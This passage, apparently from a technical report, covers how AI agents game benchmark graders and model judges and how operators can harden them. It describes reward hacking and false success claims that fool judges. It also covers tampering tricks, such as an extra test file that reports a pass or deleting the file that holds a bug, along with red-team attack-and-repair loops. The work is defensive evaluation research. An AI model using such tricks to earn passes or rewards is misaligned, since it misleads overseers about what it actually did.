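*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) refined these results by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks as n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a participant with several accounts. In its analysis, the number of test items needed to keep the error within a fixed bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For agents, each parallel attempt that can share its results counts as another account.

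Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method checks conclusions drawn from data the participant can see against a holdout, which is data kept back for that purpose. In a grader, the public tests could serve as the visible data and the hidden tests as the holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a submission's average scores on the two. If the scores are close, it returns the public score, which the agent already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

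Suppose the threshold is 3 points and the budget is 10. If an interpreter scores 90% on the public tests and 89% on the hidden ones, the grader will usually return 90% and leave the budget at 10. An interpreter that has memorised the public tests might score 100% on those and 60% on the hidden ones. The grader would then return a figure near 60% and reduce the budget to 9. The random noise prevents the agent from working out the exact hidden score or threshold.

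In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the second condition as the method's main limit. An agent that keeps tailoring its work to the public tests would soon exhaust the budget of overfitting queries. The formula in the proof also requires a very large holdout, about 16 million hidden items for 400 queries, a budget of 10, an accuracy of 10 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues chose simple parameters for clarity and note that tighter ones are possible, but the theorem can't be expected to protect a test with a few hundred items.

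Both methods also assume that the test items are a random sample from one population. Coding tests usually are not, because a person writes each one to check something specific. The Ladder and the reusable holdout are still sensible ways to reveal less, but their guarantees do not apply to handwritten tests.

Another remedy is to use new test inputs for every submission, so that earlier results no longer describe the current test. In the ABS task, a trusted reference interpreter could slice randomly generated strings and supply the expected values. The operator must use a new secret seed each time. This remedy works only where a program can calculate the right answer. The agent can also still learn patterns in the generated inputs. If the generator never produced a negative step, for instance, an agent could discover that handling negative steps does not affect its score. New inputs also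 give a wrong submission another chance to pass by luck, so the limit on submissions is still necessary.

The most dependable check is a final hidden test set that the grader uses once, after the last submission. Kaggle competitions already do this, using one part of the test data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) argues that the final evaluation should use only examples whose scores the system has never reported. With 400 yes/no items, the margin of error is then at most about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many times the agent queried the other tests. If the operator publishes the final score and lets the agent try again, the agent can use that score as feedback, so the next final evaluation needs a new set.

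### When the verdict is a training reward

Reinforcement learning always gives the model feedback, because the reward changes the model even if no score appears in its context. Training that runs 16 attempts at a task in each of 500 rounds uses 8,000 verdicts on that task. Someone who deliberately combined 8,000 scores could recover nearly all the answers to 400 yes/no items. Training uses the information much less efficiently, but it still favours any behaviour that happens to fit those particular tests.

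The Ladder does not solve this problem, because training depends on differences in reward between attempts and the Ladder would return the same score for most of them. A strict limit on the number of verdicts would end the training early.

Using new inputs for each attempt is a better option, since a model cannot gain from memorising answers that will not appear again. Where that isn't possible, the developer can use more tasks and repeat each less often. The developer can also withhold all feedback except the reward from the model. Test logs and error messages may help an agent within an attempt, but they reveal far more than a number does, and training works without them.

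Choosing between a pass/fail reward and a partial score is harder. A partial score rewards an interpreter with 100 correct outputs more than one with 50, which helps when no attempt passes yet. It also rewards progress on individual hidden inputs, even when the model has memorised them. A pass/fail reward avoids this, but if all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model has no difference to learn from. A developer could use partial scores on public or freshly generated tests and a pass/fail reward on the fixed hidden tests.

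The developer also needs tasks that never contribute to the reward. As with BAITBENCH's held-out data, a growing gap between the reward and the score on these tasks points to reward hacking. Thresholdout suits this purpose because the developer mainly needs to know when the two scores diverge. But a developer who adjusts training after each check is also adapting to the results, even though no agent sees them. The developer should therefore keep a final set of tasks unused until training is finished.

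## Using a language model as the grader

Comparing outputs with expected values works for the ABS interpreter because somebody could write down the right answers in advance. If the agent must also write a page of documentation that teaches newcomers to slice strings, a program can run the page's examples and compare the results, but this doesn't test whether a newcomer would follow the explanation. Reports and designs raise the same difficulty, as do many tasks on a screen, where success may depend on how a slide looks. Grading such work takes judgement. People can do it, but they are slow and expensive, so operators often use a language model instead.

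### Coded checks, model judges and people

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) compared two ways of grading computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screen and files. A coded check is a small program that opens the agent's output and tests it, for example by adding up a column. A model judge scores the work using a reference answer and a rubric. The table adds human graders to the comparison.

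| | Coded checks | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to run, but someone has to write them for each task | Moderate per verdict, high as a training reward | Highest, especially for long runs |
| Coverage | Only what the author thought to check | Layout, reasoning and meaning, if the judge receives them | Widest, though reviewers miss details |
| Consistency | Same verdict for the same input | Can vary on identical input | Reviewers often disagree |
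| Openness to persuasion | Cannot be argued with, but may have loopholes | High | Some |

Scale's own judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a coded check scored all three the same. People are not very consistent either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators decide whether recorded web tasks had succeeded. Agreement between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

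Coded checks can miss serious errors. Shi and colleagues changed the most important number in each of 38 documents, and none of the 38 coded graders failed the altered version. Twenty-five graders did not detect the change. The other 13 did, but the affected item was one of many in a weighted average, so the score fell by at most 10.7%.

A model judge can also give credit for work it cannot see. One of Scale's judges received the text and tables of a financial memo but not its charts. It gave credit for the chart items anyway, while noting that it could not verify them. After Scale added a step in which a vision model read the charts, the judge caught a bar that showed a loss as a gain.

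Code seems more accurate than a model judge when a condition can be coded carefully. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded verifier matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. The advantage depends on how good the code is. In *SCALECUA* (2026), checks written by a model agreed with expert reviewers on only 82.5% of 160 runs. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend coding every rubric item that a program can evaluate accurately and leaving the rest to a model judge.

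Human judgments remain the reference for most of these comparisons, but people need a lot of time to review a long run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives this as the reason for using model judges on runs of hundreds of steps. The material was bulky even for a model, with up to 500 megabytes of screenshots in one request.

### The submission as a channel of influence

An operator can run a model judge on a separate machine, where the agent cannot edit the judge's prompt or output. The judge still has to read the documentation page, which the agent wrote. The judging program for the ABS interpreter also receives data from the agent's side, but it only compares values. A language model interprets what it reads, and it receives its instructions and the material to be judged as one sequence of text. The agent can therefore influence the verdict without breaking any isolation. Wang and colleagues include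 questions about this weakness in their checklist.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that give the judge a command from attacks that change the content it evaluates. A filter that looks for the typical signs of a command works better against the first kind, because misleading content contains no command.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models, which found judges vulnerable across tasks and model families. Rewording the judge's prompt template changed the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so operators should test the exact prompt they will use. Of the two most effective defences, changing how the input splits into tokens (the units a model reads) made the judge worse at ordinary grading, and using a separate detector model was expensive.

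Warning a model judge about manipulation is less effective than using a specialised detector. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested both on 100 scientific papers containing computer-generated strings designed to sway a model reviewer. The detector caught about 95% of them, and a model that had been told about this kind of attack caught about 75%.

False claims of success are harder to filter, because an honest agent also reports what it has done. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates their effect. A language model rewrote only the agent's commentary on its reasoning in 800 recorded runs of web agents, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine model judges then decided whether each run had succeeded. In one run, the user wanted to check in on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The rewritten commentary claimed that the agent had selected the right date, and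 a judge changed its verdict from fail to pass.

Invented progress raised the false-pass rate (the share of failed runs that a judge passes) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and by about 7.5 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A more confident tone with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be harder to mislead. However, judges with similar accuracy on the original runs differed widely in how much the rewriting affected them, so high accuracy does not show that a judge can resist such rewriting.

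False claims about others' opinions can also mislead a judge. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) showed judges a forged verdict attributed to another judge, which overturned 35.4% of initially correct verdicts on one dataset and 33.2% on another. Genuine but mistaken statements from other judges overturned 23.6% and 12.5%, so panel members should vote before they see each other's verdicts. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised the scores that all 14 judges tested gave to incorrect maths solutions.

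Surface features can sway a judge even when the submission contains no command or false claim. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as recent to those labelled as old, and answers attributed to an expert to those attributed to a language model. They rarely mentioned the date labels in their written reasons, so an operator who reads those reasons will probably miss this bias. When dates and author names don't matter to the task, it is safer to delete them before judging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites experiments in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as model judges.

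A judge that is robust on one task may not be robust on another. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested how well a judge applied two sets of financial rules. In one stress test, its accuracy fell from 74% to 27% on one set but stayed at 92% on the other.

### Why a second copy is only partly independent

A fresh instance of the agent's own model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It can therefore share the agent's misunderstandings, even if it doesn't favor its own output.

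*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how shared mistakes distort scores. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is grading marks that answer as correct. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underestimated the accuracy of better models.

A more capable model is not always a better judge of a particular task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model praised a bug in a task about time intervals. When the researchers asked it to do the task, it succeeded once in three attempts, and its answers contained variants of the same mistake. A smaller model solved the task three times out of three and was not fooled by the bug when judging. Having the judge write its own solution before grading helped on this task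 but backfired on one that neither model could solve. An operator can test beforehand whether a judge can do the task, and this test cost the researchers about 15 pence for the frontier model.

Using several judges seems like a natural remedy, and its value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. A panel of n judges then provides about as much information as

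n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The formula describes how precisely the votes estimate an average, so it does not directly predict how often the majority is right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors were correlated (ρ = 0.56). The three judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

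Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model, so combining the two kinds provides more independent information, but the small models were also much less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

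*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

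The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, but an operator would not know in advance which judge that was. These items are short and partly subjective, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents' work. Shared errors do not seem to be limited to language models that write out their verdicts, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that these models also share errors with specialised decision models.

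An operator can still send cases to a person when the judges disagree. This will miss errors the judges share, so the person should also see some cases where the judges agree.

### What tests of the defences found

An operator could remove the agent's commentary and show only the result, so that the commentary can't mislead the judge. In *Gaming the Judge*, this made judges miss more real successes, up to 13 percentage points more for o4-mini, probably because they could no longer tell what some actions were for. Keeping the commentary but warning the judge about it lowered the increase in false passes from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Taking a majority vote of 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o by only about a tenth. The researchers conclude that such measures mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at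 telling real progress from false claims.

Removing the agent's commentary also can't protect the judge when the work being graded is text. The operator can discard a cover note in which the agent calls its documentation excellent, but the judge still has to read the documentation.

Extracting facts in a fixed format before anyone decides on a verdict can reduce this exposure. For the slicing page, a model could list each example and the result the page claims for it. After a schema check, a trusted program could run the examples on a reference interpreter and compare the results. The model might still leave out a wrong example, so the program should also count the examples on the page and reject an incomplete list. A judge would still need to assess the clarity of the explanation, but its opinion would no longer affect the factual part of the verdict.

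The rubric also needs protection from the agent's influence. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single request, it adapted the criteria to what the agent had done. Their Universal Verifier writes the rubric from the task alone. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support.

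The Universal Verifier passed 1% of failed runs in the dataset used to develop it and 8% in an outside dataset. On the outside dataset, an earlier judge, WebJudge, passed 40% of failed runs with its original model and 26% with the newer model that the Universal Verifier uses, so the improvement came largely from the method. However, the Universal Verifier also rejected 31% of the outside dataset's successful runs. Upgrading the model alone can also make a judge reject more successful runs. When WebVoyager's judge moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of failed runs it passed on the development dataset fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

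The grader in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can look for evidence outside the record by inspecting files, databases and the screen after the agent has stopped. Every finding must cite an inspection, and the surrounding software rejects citations to inspections that did not take place. The grader can use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but it cannot mark a requirement as met on those claims alone. If the evidence is inconclusive, the grader abstains.

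The table gives false-pass rates in three test environments and counts abstentions as fails. The model judge saw only the final screenshot, and the generated check was a script that a model wrote for each task.

| Environment | Model judge | Generated check | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

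VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. In one case, the user wanted one video but the agent recorded three clips. The other two graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records. A judge that sees only the screen can't check such records. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports that its judge wrongly passed steps when another window covered the result.

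The comparison probably makes VeriCUA look better than it is, because a judge with one screenshot is a weak baseline and VeriCUA abstained on 18–30% of tasks. However, about 18 of its 28 false passes in OSWorld were runs that the benchmark's official checker had wrongly failed. In an early set of tests, VeriCUA used 39,200 tokens per task, against 16,200 for the generated check. It also reads its evidence from the machine the agent has just used, so an agent that falsified the media records could mislead it. Important evidence should therefore come from somewhere the agent can't write to.

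A judge from a different model family avoids some of the favouritism a model shows its own output. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it will still make many of the mistakes that capable models share. Using one is easy and still sensible, but an operator should not treat agreement between models from two families as agreement between independent judges.

Coded checks that the judge cannot override, which Shi and colleagues call hard gates, limit the damage when the judge is wrongly persuaded. If an example on the slicing page gives the wrong result, the page fails whatever score the judge gives the writing. The judge can still reject a page that passes the gates. Shi and colleagues recommend this design but do not report a test of it. In their experiment with 38 altered documents, a gate on the altered number could have failed at most the 13 in which a check had detected the change.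 Catching the other 25 would have required better checks.

### Estimating how often a judge is wrong

Some false passes will remain whatever defences an operator uses, but the operator can estimate how many by having people review a random sample. In a hypothetical example, the operator draws 200 submissions at random from everything a judge has graded. Reviewers who do not know the judge's verdicts find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The judge passed 108 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so its estimated false-pass rate is 8/80, or 10%.

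Another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of plausible rates. With p = 0.10, n = 80 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 5.2% and 18.5%. The true rate could be half the estimate or nearly twice as high. Someone deciding whether to trust accepted work needs a different figure, the share of passes that are wrong. That is 8 out of 116, or 6.9%, with an interval from 3.5% to 13.0%.

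Small samples leave much more doubt. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled as successful and considered 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. That is 27%, with an interval from 14% to 44%. Even if the judge had passed none of the 80 wrong submissions, the upper limit on its false-pass rate would still be 4.6%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 380 wrong submissions with no false passes.

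The interval covers only sampling error, and the reviewers can be wrong too. Rosset and colleagues first had annotators decide without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and then showed them its reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Many had probably missed a real fault, but some may have deferred to the model. Recording a blind verdict first preserves an independent opinion, and a second look can then catch what the reviewer overlooked.

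Human labels can also correct a judge's confidence. In the benchmark on financial rules, the judge's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points. Adjusting the scores with 20 labelled examples reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points. The adjustment makes the scores easier to interpret but does not help the judge distinguish good work from bad.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare attacks. If 1% of submissions manipulate the judge, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The estimate also applies only to the kind of submissions the operator sampled. When the verdict is a training reward, submissions change as training proceeds, so the operator needs to keep drawing new samples.

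## Testing the grader before relying on it

An operator can run the grader on submissions whose correct verdicts are already known, and so find many of its errors before agents submit any work. Reviewing a sample of verdicts finds errors only afterward.

### Four kinds of test submission

Houlamy and colleagues add a converted task to SplitBench only after its grader gives the right verdict on four kinds of test submission, a procedure they call qualification. The table shows this procedure for the ABS task. The examples in the last two rows are invented.

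| Test submission | Example for the ABS task | Required verdict | What the opposite verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good solution | The reference solution that comes with the task | Pass | The grader is broken or too strict |
| Unchanged workspace | The original interpreter, which has no steps | Fail | The grader rewards work nobody did |
| Plausible wrong solutions | An interpreter that ignores the sign of the step | Fail | The acceptance conditions have a gap |
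| Tampering attempts | An extra test file that reports a pass | Fail | The agent can influence the verdict |

The order matters because a grader that rejected everything would give the right verdict in the last three tests, so those results mean little until the grader has accepted a good solution. The first test also checks the task itself. In two of the 202 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert, the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests.

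The operator can test the grader by running it on the workspace before the agent starts. If the workspace passes, either the grader accepts everything or its checks were already true. The operator should run this test on every task, since a fault may affect only one. The operator can also submit work that crashes and work that never finishes, to confirm that the grader fails both.

Wrong solutions test a grader best when they are nearly right. An interpreter that returns "ace" for `"abcdef"[::2]` but mishandles a step of −1 is a harder test than one that does not compile. Houlamy and colleagues target their wrong solutions at the places where a converted check differs most from the original, such as a numerical tolerance. Because they want to preserve the original grading, they only require the original and converted graders to give each wrong solution the same verdict. If both accept it,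 the converted grader has kept the original's weakness. A new grader has no original to match, so its builder should require every wrong solution to fail.

Testers should make at least one tampering attempt for each listed way to reach the score. An attempt can fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a typing error, so failure alone doesn't show that the grader blocked it. Running the same attempt against a weaker grader helps rule this out. For example, one of SplitBench's test submissions adds a file that prints a pass for every expected test. The original grader accepts the submission, which shows that the attack works, and SplitBench rejects it.

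A change to the grader or the environment can invalidate any of these results, so the operator has to repeat the tests afterwards. When Houlamy and colleagues changed a conversion rule mid-project, they had a new agent update every earlier conversion the rule affected and another agent review the updates.

### What test submissions miss

Test submissions reveal only the faults they trigger. Wang and colleagues designed their Agent-Eval Checklist for people who inspect the grader directly. It has 30 yes/no questions in seven groups: isolation, handling of the agent's output, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing.

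Several of the questions concern faults that testing with a few submissions could easily miss. A grader may import a validation function and never call it. It may score a whole category of tasks without checking the content. Graders often tidy answers before comparing them, for example by removing commas and currency symbols, which can make different answers look the same. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the tidying code with pairs of answers that should not match.

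Other questions concern unnecessary permissions, such as administrator rights in the agent's container or write access to folders on the host. A test submission would reveal these only if it used them. Wang and colleagues advise reviewing permissions for each task instead of applying one broad default to the whole benchmark. For model judges, they recommend marking clearly where the agent's text begins and ends, and removing anything in it that looks like an instruction. Reviewers should also ask, for every input the scorer reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

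None of the checklist's 30 questions covers whether a correct solution passes. A grader that rejected all work could satisfy the checklist, so an operator also needs the test submissions.

### SplitBench's trial on two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. One instance of Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each task's grading and created the test submissions, and a second reviewed the result, looking for ways to break it. The two instances repeated this until the reviewer approved, usually after two rounds.

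The agents converted 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89, for a total of 180. Fourteen of the other 22 needed something that SplitBench deliberately does not support, such as a running server, special system privileges or a speed target. Five exceeded limits on size or hardware, two had the faulty reference solutions, and the model's safeguards stopped the work on one.

The median task cost about $10 at public prices and took just under two hours, and all 180 tasks cost about $3,000. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and the revisions after rule changes. The second agent was clearly necessary, because it found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them.

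For the qualification tests, the agents wrote 429 tampering attempts tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%). In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to fix a security flaw in a program, and the grader accepted a submission that just deleted the file containing the flaw.

SplitBench admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attempt, so it was certain to accept none of the 429. The original graders' 230 acceptances are more informative, because nobody adjusted those graders to produce them. But they don't show how often agents would succeed in normal use, because the converting agents chose which attacks to write.

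Houlamy and colleagues then tested whether the graders for the converted tasks judged ordinary work the same way as the original graders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted every task four times, twice in the original set-up and twice in SplitBench. The original and converted graders both judged the files from each attempt. The researchers excluded five tasks whose original tests depend on something that copying the files does not preserve, such as a running server, and 26 further comparisons for other reasons. In the remaining 1,374 comparisons, the graders agreed 98.7% of the time. Both passed roughly 70% of the work, so they would have agreed about 60% of the time if their verdicts had been unrelated.

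Of the 18 disagreements, 17 came from crashed tests that an original grader counted as passes or from test files that the agents had changed. In the other, the submission's result depended on timing, so the same files could pass one run and fail the next. An operator who sees a good solution fail should therefore grade it again before blaming the grader.

The tasks were also about as hard as before. Over two runs, Sonnet 5.5 passed 241 of 360 attempts in the original set-up and 243 in SplitBench, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed 284 of 358 in the original and 274 in SplitBench. Agents took about the same time in both. But verdicts that agree with the original graders can still be wrong, because a faithful conversion also reproduces the original's mistakes.

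In the final test, a separate series of attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get a passing verdict for each task without solving it. It tried once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well, but it never had the hidden data. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 307.

SplitBench rejected 243 of the 307 attempts. The attacker passed without solving the task in 22 of 139 attempts (16%) when it had limited knowledge and in 42 of 168 (25%) when it had the grading code. None of these 64 passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. In most, the attacker exploited weak tests that the conversions had kept, and in two it exploited mistakes in the conversions. The automated review had missed both mistakes, so Houlamy and colleagues advise anyone who doesn't run similar attacks to have a person check each conversion.

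They also ran the attacker against the original graders, but the attacker's safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 it completed, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The attempts that got past the safeguards may not be typical, so these numbers don't allow a precise comparison.

### What no successes in 307 attempts can prove

If an attack never succeeds in n independent attempts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The limit is the rate p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

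(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 307 attempts, this gives 3/307, or about 1%. The figure applies only to passes through a flaw in SplitBench. Counting all methods, the attacker got unsolved work accepted in 64 of the 307 attempts, or 21%.

The 1% limit also holds only for this attacker under these conditions. Another model, or the same model with more time, might find something that Claude Opus 5.5 missed. The limit also doesn't cover container escapes or attacks on the network controls, which the researchers told the model not to try so that its safeguards wouldn't stop the work. They reviewed the code for the container and network controls separately.

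The attempts were probably not independent either. The same model made all of them against the same framework, and it attacked most tasks twice. If the two attempts on a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be at most 180 independent trials and the limit would rise to about 1.7%. More seriously, a model that overlooks a flaw in SplitBench on one task may overlook it on all of them. In the extreme case, the 307 attempts would amount to a single trial, and one failed attack is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%.

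Even a true rate of 1% could be too high for training. If a developer graded 8,000 attempts and every agent attacked as persistently as this one, about 80 attacks would succeed and earn a reward.

### Letting agents repair the grader

A model that can find weaknesses can also help remove them. Wang and colleagues extended BenchJack into a loop in which it attacks a benchmark, a coding agent repairs the flaws the attack exploited, and BenchJack attacks the repaired version. The loop ends when BenchJack has no working attack left or the remaining flaws require a redesign.

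After one round of repairs, the original attacks had almost stopped working. But when BenchJack looked for new attacks, it found that the number of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the repaired benchmarks. An operator who reran only the original attacks would have wrongly concluded that most of the repairs had worked.

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on four of the more securely designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by attacking fell from near 100% to under 10%, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. All four had already responded well to one round, so the result does not show that the loop would work on the other benchmarks.

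In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models can protect graders against stronger ones. They first moved each grader into a separate environment. Then, for up to 15 rounds, one instance of a weaker model read the grader's code and attacked the grader, and another instance repaired whatever the first had exploited. Finally, three stronger models attacked the resulting graders.

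The researchers used 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 53 from KernelBench (where agents write fast programs for graphics processors), and 155 from SETA (a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks). The table gives the share of attacks by an attacker able to read the grader's code that succeeded before and after the whole process. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the required score and a model judge confirmed the cheating.

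| Attacker | Terminal-Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% → 49% | 96% → 63% | 81% → 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% → 63% | 98% → 81% | 99% → 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% → 40% | 64% → 44% | 93% → 72% |

Every success rate fell after the repairs, but strong attackers still succeeded often. With the grading code and three attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 got past the grader at least once on 72% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Without the code, 12% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench succeeded, down from 70% before the repairs. An operator who can't be sure that the grading code will stay secret should rely on the higher figures, from attackers who had the code.

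Repeated rounds of attack and repair made the grader harder to fool. When Claude Opus 5 could read the grader's code, its attack success rate on Terminal-Bench was 96% after the move to a separate environment, 77% after two rounds of repair, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. Collecting attacks first and repairing everything once, with the same checks on each repair, reduced it only to 83%. Letting the weaker attacker read the grader's code also helped. Without that access, the final rate was 91%.

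One Terminal-Bench task shows why a single repair may not be enough. Its grader checked results using a comparison function that the submitted code could replace. A single repair added new tests but still relied on that function. When attack and repair were repeated, the attacker exploited the function, and the repairs eventually moved the comparison out of the submission's reach. Claude Opus 5 then beat the grader that had been repaired once in all three attempts, and the repeatedly repaired grader in none.

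The loop can stop too early, because it may treat a grader as robust after three failed attacks in a row. By the same calculation as before, three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%, even for the weaker model that made the attacks. A stronger model may succeed more often. More attempts before stopping would give better evidence, and the budget allows for them. The recorded cost of the whole loop averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, although this excludes some model calls.

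Houlamy and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to a design that still computes the verdict where the agent's code runs. Their own attacker succeeded in 25% of attempts when it could read the code. The two studies used different models, tasks and rules, so the gap between 25% and 63% is only suggestive, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that repairs work best when the design already separates the agent from the grader.

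### Keeping repairs from rejecting honest work

Rejecting every submission is the easiest way to stop every attack. A repair loop that measured only successful attacks would count this as a complete success, so it must also test that honest solutions still pass. Zeng and colleagues accept a repair only after three checks.

First, a model reviews the change and rejects it if it removes an important test or alters what the task requires. Next, the repaired grader must accept known good solutions from earlier honest attempts and from the task's author. Finally, a new agent that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code must solve the task and pass.

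The last check can find a problem that testing with the known solutions misses. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. A repair limited which files could reach the grader, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The new agent then wrote a correct program that the grader rejected because the repair had blocked a file it needed. The loop sent the repair back, and the next version let the file through while keeping the added protection.

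With all three checks, Claude Opus 5 passed 91% of its honest attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 93% before any changes. Without the checks, it passed only 71%. Attacks with access to the code succeeded slightly less often without the checks (58% instead of 63%), so an operator who looked only at security would have chosen the grader that rejected far more honest work.

Each check's contribution is harder to determine. Dropping the known solutions lowered the honest pass rate to 88%, while dropping either of the other checks hardly changed it. Each version had about 300 honest attempts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

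The effect on honest work varied. On SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of that drop may be an improvement, because a stricter grader should reject wrong solutions that the old one accepted, and Zeng and colleagues counted every pass in these attempts without checking whether the work was correct. Finding out would require reading the newly rejected submissions.

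### Checking individual runs

An agent may still find a route that none of these tests covered, so some operators will want to check live runs too. Zheng and colleagues' BenchShield gives each run an integrity verdict, separate from the grader's verdict on the task. In the telecom task, the run with the downloaded groupings passed, but its integrity verdict is AgentViolation. By BenchShield's definitions, an honest run on the same task would be VectorExposed, because the route would be open but the agent would not have used it.

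BenchShield checks recorded events against fixed rules. It also has language models examine separate parts of the evidence and attach labels. A label can flag a run but cannot change the recorded events. If the software encounters an event that it does not recognise and that might affect the score, the integrity verdict is Inconclusive.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 144 runs of tasks where the files alone were not enough to tell whether an agent had cheated. The table shows how many runs of each kind received each integrity verdict.

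| Integrity verdict | Meaning | Honest, no open route | Honest, open route | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | The evidence satisfies every active check | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| VectorExposed | A route was open, with no evidence of use | 0 | 37 | 2 |
| AgentViolation | The agent tried or used a forbidden route | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Inconclusive | The evidence is missing or contradictory | 0 | 10 | 8 |

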